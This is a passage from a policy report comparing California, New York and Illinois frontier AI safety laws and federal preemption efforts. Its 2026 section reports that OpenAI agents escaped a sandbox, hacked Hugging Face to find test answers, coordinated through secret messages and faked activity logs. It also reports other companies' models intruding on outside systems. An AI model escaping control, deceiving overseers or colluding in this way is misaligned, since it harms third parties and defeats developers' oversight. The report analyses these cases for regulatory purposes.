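The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year from January 2027. It cannot change them itself, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute thresholds.

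### What they must disclose

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

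- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models in-house. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

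SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the practices it requires developers to describe. A developer could meet the requirement to address outside assessment by writing that it will consult assessors when it sees fit. But it must follow whatever it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model.

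A company needs no transparency report for a model it keeps for itself, because releasing a model means making it available to a third party. Large developers instead send OES confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. A company that made no such assessment would have nothing to summarise, although its framework must explain how it assesses these risks.

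Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

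If foreign spies stole the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as long as nobody had been hurt yet. This is probably the worst gap in the law, because the government would want to know before anyone used the model. Ziosi and colleagues support the law but write that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

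The public cannot obtain the incident reports or internal-use summaries through a records request. From 2027, OES will publish anonymised totals each year. Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

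### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 1047 a "stricter version" of the new law, and SB 1047 was stricter in nearly every provision.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in training compute | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Compute threshold kept, cost test dropped |
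| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Narrowed |
| Published safety plan | Detailed enough for outsiders to check, with the full text available to the attorney general | Must cover ten subjects, with no express right for officials to see the full text | Narrowed |
| Report at model release | Compliance statement to the attorney general | Public transparency report | Changed |
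| Internal use | Signed compliance statement within 30 days of first use | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | Narrowed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including thefts of weights that raised the risk of catastrophe | Within 15 days, including thefts of weights only if someone is hurt | Narrowed |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Narrowed |
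| Independent audits | Every year | None | Dropped |
| Records on computing cluster customers | Available to the attorney general | None | Dropped |
| Reasonable care, shutdown ability and limits on release | Required | None | Dropped |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Reduced |
| When fines apply | After harm or an imminent threat | After any listed violation | Widened |

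As the last row shows, SB 53, unlike SB 1047, allows a fine for a late incident report even if the delay did no harm. The fines are small, but they fit a disclosure law better, because a missing report often does no visible harm.

### Whistleblowers

According to the July 2025 press release, SB 53 would protect "employees and contractors". The final law's special protections cover only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, as well as employees in other jobs who might come across a problem. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

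A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and normally show the reports to directors every quarter.

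The best reply to the criticism is that other employees can still report violations under California's existing general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. SB 53 expressly preserves that right. An engineer outside the safety team can therefore report that the company is ignoring its published framework, because ignoring the framework is itself a violation.

That answers only part of the objection. The preserved right applies to violations, so an engineer who notices a serious danger that breaks no rule has less protection than a colleague on the safety team. The clause also covers only employees, which leaves out the contractors who do a good deal of model testing. Winshell is right about who lost protection, though "illusion" is too strong a word for the law as a whole.

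### What the companies got

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the final vote. It had good reason to, since the law is closer to the company's July 2024 counterproposal than to SB 1047. SB 53 has the 15-day deadline for incident reports that Anthropic wanted, lets developers design their own plans, and omits the customer checks and contractor protections that the company had opposed. Before any harm occurs, the state can act mainly when a company fails to publish its plan, breaks it or lies about it, which is close to what Anthropic had suggested.

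SB 53 is weaker than that counterproposal on liability. It leaves existing liability law unchanged, whereas Anthropic had accepted more liability for companies with poor safety plans.

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It got a much narrower concession, a clause on federal standards for incident reporting.

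Other opponents of SB 1047 also got much of what they wanted. The revenue test spares startups most of the compliance work. Companies that release model weights no longer have to worry that the new law will make them responsible for what others do with those weights. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. Lobbying very likely contributed, but Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill.

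### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, three months before California's legislature passed its own. The State Senate passed the act on June 12, 2025. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, its sponsor, Gounardes (2025), compared AI without safety rules to a car without seatbelts or airbags.

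The June text, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much closer to SB 1047. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It used SB 1047's thresholds for compute and training cost, but also covered cheaper models that a developer had trained on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Officials could have seen the safety plan with almost no redactions. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

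Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on December 19, 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York governors often settle such disagreements through a follow-up bill called a chapter amendment. The amendment passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

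The original, stricter law was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so it seems to have been in force for eight days. By then the legislature had passed the replacement, which moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

The amendment replaced most of New York's original law with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It removed the ban on unreasonably risky models and the requirement to keep test records, and cut the maximum fine by 90%. It also adopted California's definition of an incident, so developers no longer have to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody.

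New York still goes further than California in several ways. Under the amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred or learning enough to believe so. Their frameworks must describe their practices "in detail". Developers also need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries on a different schedule.

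A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will run the scheme. Large developers must file a statement with the office listing their main owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. They must also share the office's running costs, which should make it less vulnerable to the kind of budget squeeze that BIS described in 2024. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

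The office can also write regulations, including new reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. This could be the most important difference from California. If the law's definition of an incident proves too narrow, New York may be able to ask for more information without passing another statute. But requirements added by regulation would also be easier to remove than those in the statute.

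The amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. It also exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research.

### Illinois adds an audit

The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously on May 27, 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Like New York, Illinois took its definitions and most of its duties from California, set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and required developers to file ownership statements and renew them every year.

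Illinois is the only state that requires an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

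The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. If a developer received its report on June 1, 2028, it would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy by July 1.

The audit addresses a weakness in California's law, under which nobody outside the developer routinely checks whether it follows its framework. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's own plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. The state is also entitled only to a redacted version of the audit report.

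Illinois also protects whistleblowers more broadly. It copied California's protections for safety staff, then amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. That act already protected employees who told a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law had been broken. An engineer outside the safety team therefore has clearer protection in Illinois than in California.

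The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers have another year before they need a framework or an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York, as passed and signed | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (framework and audits a year later) |
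| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement | No | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower provisions | Safety staff | None | None | Safety staff, and any employee who reports a violation |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

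Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimated these states make up about 40% of the American AI market. From 2027, a developer that discovers an incident will normally have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois. It will have 15 days to tell California, but would have little reason to wait that long.

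The overlap also makes the duties harder to remove. If California repealed SB 53, New York would still require a framework and incident reports from developers. But a single act of Congress could override all three laws, and there have already been attempts to do this.

### Meeting state duties through federal standards

Each law allows a developer to meet some of its state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency first decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own requirements. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it breaks that standard, it has also broken state law.

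In California and New York, this option applies only to incident reports. A developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and submit its internal-use summaries. It would also have to send New York a copy of any incident report it files with the federal government under this option, but California would not necessarily receive one.

Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois version broader because it can also cover the framework and the audit. But it is harder to use, because a federal standard would qualify only if it required independent audits as well as incident reports. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and developers had no qualifying federal standard to choose.

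The clauses could help the state laws survive a court challenge. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress did not say so, for example because the two conflict. Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses make such a finding less likely, since a company can avoid overlapping demands by choosing the federal ones. The clauses would not protect the state laws if Congress expressly overrode them.

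They also cover the case where a federal standard is repealed. Suppose Commerce issued a rule on incident reports in 2027, California's OES accepted it as equivalent, and a developer chose to follow it. If a new president's Commerce Department repealed the rule in 2029, OES would have to withdraw its acceptance, and the developer would again owe its reports to California. When Trump revoked Order 14110 in 2025, no state law of this kind was in force to replace it.

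## 2026: what the state laws have produced so far

Only California's SB 53 has been in force long enough to judge. It gave outsiders written safety commitments to compare with what companies did, and a watchdog group soon accused OpenAI of violating its commitments. The law has been less effective at getting accidents reported to the state. When OpenAI's models hacked another company in the summer, a state official said the incident was not serious enough to require a report under the law.

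### What developers have published

The major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, but not all of them reported enough or did so consistently, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, a new document written for the law. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would place the model in a tier from one to three in each category, with safeguards for each tier. Outsiders can check for these assessments by looking for the four tiers in a model's system card.

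The nonprofit Future of Life Institute assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year. Its AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The finding is about safety commitments in general, not compliance with SB 53, which lets developers weaken their frameworks if they publish the change.

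### The accusations against OpenAI

The first accusation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its older Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring protections at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

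OpenAI answered that it needed those protections only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. The company admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, disagreed that it was ambiguous. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending the framework before the release. A court case would depend on a few words in OpenAI's own framework, and the court might accept the company's reading of them.

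The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is harder to answer. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that none of the three system cards gives a risk tier in any of the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But that framework does not assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project, and OpenAI's models had escaped the company's control that summer.

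OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit "specific regulatory requirements". That does not explain why the tiers are missing. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. OpenAI should therefore have summarised any assessment it made of the risk of losing control, and if it made none, it appears to have broken its own framework.

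If the state treated each of the three releases as one violation, it could collect at most $3 million. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI's promise was so precise, and other developers may conclude that a vaguer framework is safer.

### What happens to incident reports

Developers submit their confidential reports and summaries to OES through a secure online portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents. CalMatters notes that legislators and the governor can see incident reports, possibly with parts removed.

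OES's first annual summary of anonymised totals is due from January 2027, and until it appears, outsiders have no official total for 2026. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, OES must leave out of the summary anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Even legislators don't seem to know whether companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. If she can't tell, voters probably can't either, though her remark is not evidence that companies are breaking the law.

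### The hack of Hugging Face

The hearing was about the most serious AI incident of the year so far. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

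Hugging Face detected the attack, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the breach on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares them with what was known about the hack in July.

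| Incident that a developer must report | Does the hack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No, the damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
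| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The hack must meet three conditions to count as the fourth kind. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but it was not yet clear from public accounts whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The second condition excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests of deception. The second condition was arguably met as well, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking within a controlled environment and did not expect an attack on a real company.

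Better evidence of deception came out in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local's summary, about 1,200 agents (models working on tasks without supervision) found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs, presumably to mislead whoever read them.

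The remaining question is whether the hack showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, since the hack injured nobody, did limited financial damage and fell far short of the scale of disaster the law describes. The opposite view is also reasonable, because hundreds of agents cooperated to break out of a leading laboratory and into another company without anyone telling them to, and a more capable group could do much more harm.

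OES took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, but a spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a weak reason to leave out incidents in which an AI developer loses control of its own models, though it is fair as a general principle, because OES would learn little from a report on every stolen password.

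To know whether it must report under the definition, a developer also has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen, which are questions an investigation should answer. Arnold and Llerena would make developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security, even if the events cause no harm.

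If the hack had qualified, the report would have been due by August 5 at the latest, 15 days after OpenAI acknowledged responsibility. It might have added little, since the law requires little more than the date and a short description, and OpenAI had already published more. Officials would still not have known how secure the sandbox was, how quickly OpenAI noticed the escape, or whether earlier incidents should have warned it. Arnold and Llerena therefore also want state agencies to have the power to investigate.

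METR and Redwood could not answer all of these questions either. OpenAI let them review only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and he is probably right. That bill's list of reportable incidents included a critical failure of safety controls and a model acting on its own, so nobody would have had to prove deception. But the incident would still have had to raise the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did.

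### Intrusions by other companies' models

Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their models. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

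SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases, according to Mission Local. The reason is clearest for Anthropic, whose September report on the four cases, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described the models as reckless but found no attempt at concealment. Without deception, a developer must report an intrusion only if it causes injury or enormous damage. The same test applies to Google, so its case would also fall outside the law unless Gemini deceived the company or did far more harm than anyone has reported.

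No incident report on any of these cases is public. A company may have filed one voluntarily, but the law would keep it confidential.

Voluntary disclosure has been slow and incomplete. In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted such failures, and KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had none. Within two months, Google and Meta had confirmed cases of their own. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not require it to. A broader reporting duty would help most with incidents like this one, before a victim or journalist has made them public.

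### What attorneys general have done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office had already sent Elon Musk's xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images made by its chatbot, a matter outside SB 53.

By early September, California attorney general Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on Politico's reporting, points to another source of leverage, the binding agreement under which Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta also said he was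 watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. It is unclear whether the investigation covers SB 53.

States without a frontier AI law also demanded answers. On August 3, Iowa led 15 states in a letter calling for transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible violations of Alabama's consumer protection laws. OpenAI said it would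 share a technical report with the relevant authorities and publish its findings.

Alabama could therefore demand information under an ordinary consumer law even though, in OES's view, California's reporting duty did not apply. But Alabama knew what to ask about only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the hack public. A subpoena is much less useful for finding an incident that a company has not disclosed.

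By mid-September there was no publicly known fine or lawsuit under SB 53. That doesn't show whether companies were complying or whether Bonta's office had rejected the Midas Project's complaints. The office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and eight months is a short time to investigate and sue a company. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law, so the Midas Project can publish its accusations but can't take them to court. Without a public case, developers have no ruling on how closely they must follow their frameworks, and they have less to fear from the law the longer that continues.

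### Pressure to strengthen the law

In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Both measures would address what went wrong in July. But the state would learn nothing more from the monitoring unless the law also required developers to report what they found.

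The request may also have been self-interested. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research at great cost. An executive at another AI company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might be unable to absorb such costs. That possibility is a reason to be careful about which companies a stricter law covers, though it matters less for incident reports, which cost little to write.

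On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revives parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A governor can act faster by order than through the legislature, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and his successor could drop the plans.

Two think tanks reviewed the state laws in the autumn, and both support starting with disclosure. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, published in November, puts more weight on producing evidence for future laws and giving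 government the means to verify it.

These differences of emphasis lead to different verdicts on the first year. SB 53 has made some progress in holding companies to their word, because OpenAI now has to defend its missing risk tiers legally, even if nobody has penalised it. The law has done poorly as a source of evidence for the state. The public learned what it knows about the Hugging Face hack from the victim, OpenAI and researchers to whom OpenAI gave access.

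Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to build up independent testing of models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also argue that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape the system for years. Some of the people involved now work for companies with a stake in those decisions. Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, to OpenAI.

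New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an intrusion like the one in July would be no easier to classify under their laws. New York could fix this by regulation. Illinois may do better at catching companies that break their promises, because its auditors should notice if a company promises risk tiers and never assigns them. Those audits do not start until 2028.

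## 2025 to 2026: attempts to override the state laws

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress twice tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. As of early December 2026, no court, agency or act of Congress is known to have blocked any part of the California, New York or Illinois laws.

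### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was part of the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed a version that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium would have halted more than 1,000 bills pending in state legislatures, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. No governor had yet signed any of the three frontier AI laws, so it would probably have blocked those too.

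Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority but limits it to provisions that mainly concern spending and taxes. The Senate Commerce Committee's text of June 5 tied the ten-year moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Only states that wanted a share of the money would have had to stop regulating AI, according to *Senate Strikes Controversial AI Provision From Big Beautiful Bill*. California could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money, so the Senate version was much weaker than the ban the House had passed.

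Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies made the moratorium their top priority and that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. A handful of Republicans opposed it, arguing that it would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on the rights of states, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

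One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, who wanted to keep the moratorium. The compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Blackburn then joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

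Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it, presumably because it was going to lose anyway. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could have removed it by joining a united Democratic caucus. Many of the other senators may have been willing to accept some limit on state laws.

That autumn, in a second attempt, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

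### What Executive Order 14365 told agencies to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In it, he argues that "50 discordant" state standards would make compliance hard, particularly for startups, and that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models. He also objects to states regulating beyond their borders. The only law he names is Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

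The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify which ones the task force should review. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment or other parts of the Constitution. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) named transparency requirements among the likely entries. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

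States on the list were to lose access to the money left in the federal broadband programme after states had paid for building networks, about $22 billion according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants. A state could then keep its AI law and still qualify for those grants by signing an agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money.

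The order could also, in theory, revive federal reporting. It gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days after Commerce published its list to start considering a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. This standard would serve a different purpose from Biden's reporting requirements, which Trump had revoked eleven months before the order. The order presents the standard as a way to displace state laws and does not mention any information the government needs.

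### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Constitution, state law is subordinate to federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself, and an executive order is none of these. The president can use an order to direct how federal officials use their existing powers, but California's attorney general does not work for the president and can keep enforcing SB 53.

Congress can override a state law by passing a statute that expressly preempts it or conflicts with it. It can also offer states money on condition that they change their laws, as the Senate's version of the moratorium would have done. An agency can preempt state law through a regulation, but only where Congress has given it power to regulate. This would be a serious obstacle for the FCC, because its powers concern communications by wire and radio, and no statute expressly gives it authority over AI models. The order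 applies its broadband conditions only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and a state that lost money could argue in court that Congress had never authorised them.

A court can block a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The task force can sue on either ground, but it has to persuade a judge.

### What came of each instruction

The Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, missed all three of their March 11, 2026 deadlines, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

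| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Set up by a memo of January 9 |
| Commerce's list of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by April 24 |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | States were still waiting for guidance on September 30 |
| FTC policy statement on state laws and truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 | Draft published on July 1 |
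| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Depends on the list |
| Proposal to Congress for a national framework | None | Four pages, published in March 2026 |

When S&P Global (2026) asked the Justice Department about the task force, the department gave it the memo. The department created another AI task force in November, but that one coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

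Commerce's delay also held up the FCC. If Commerce had met its deadline, the FCC would have had until June 9 to begin considering whether to adopt a standard. The order did not require the FCC to adopt one.

The broadband conditions were also delayed. After missing the deadline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he expected to have a plan within two months. In September NTIA, the agency in charge of the money, was still telling states not to expect further guidance soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of the month, six senators from both parties pressed the agency for guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). One was Susan Collins, who had helped to defeat the moratorium. The threat to withhold money works only if states believe it, and the delay has also held back money from states that have no AI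 law.

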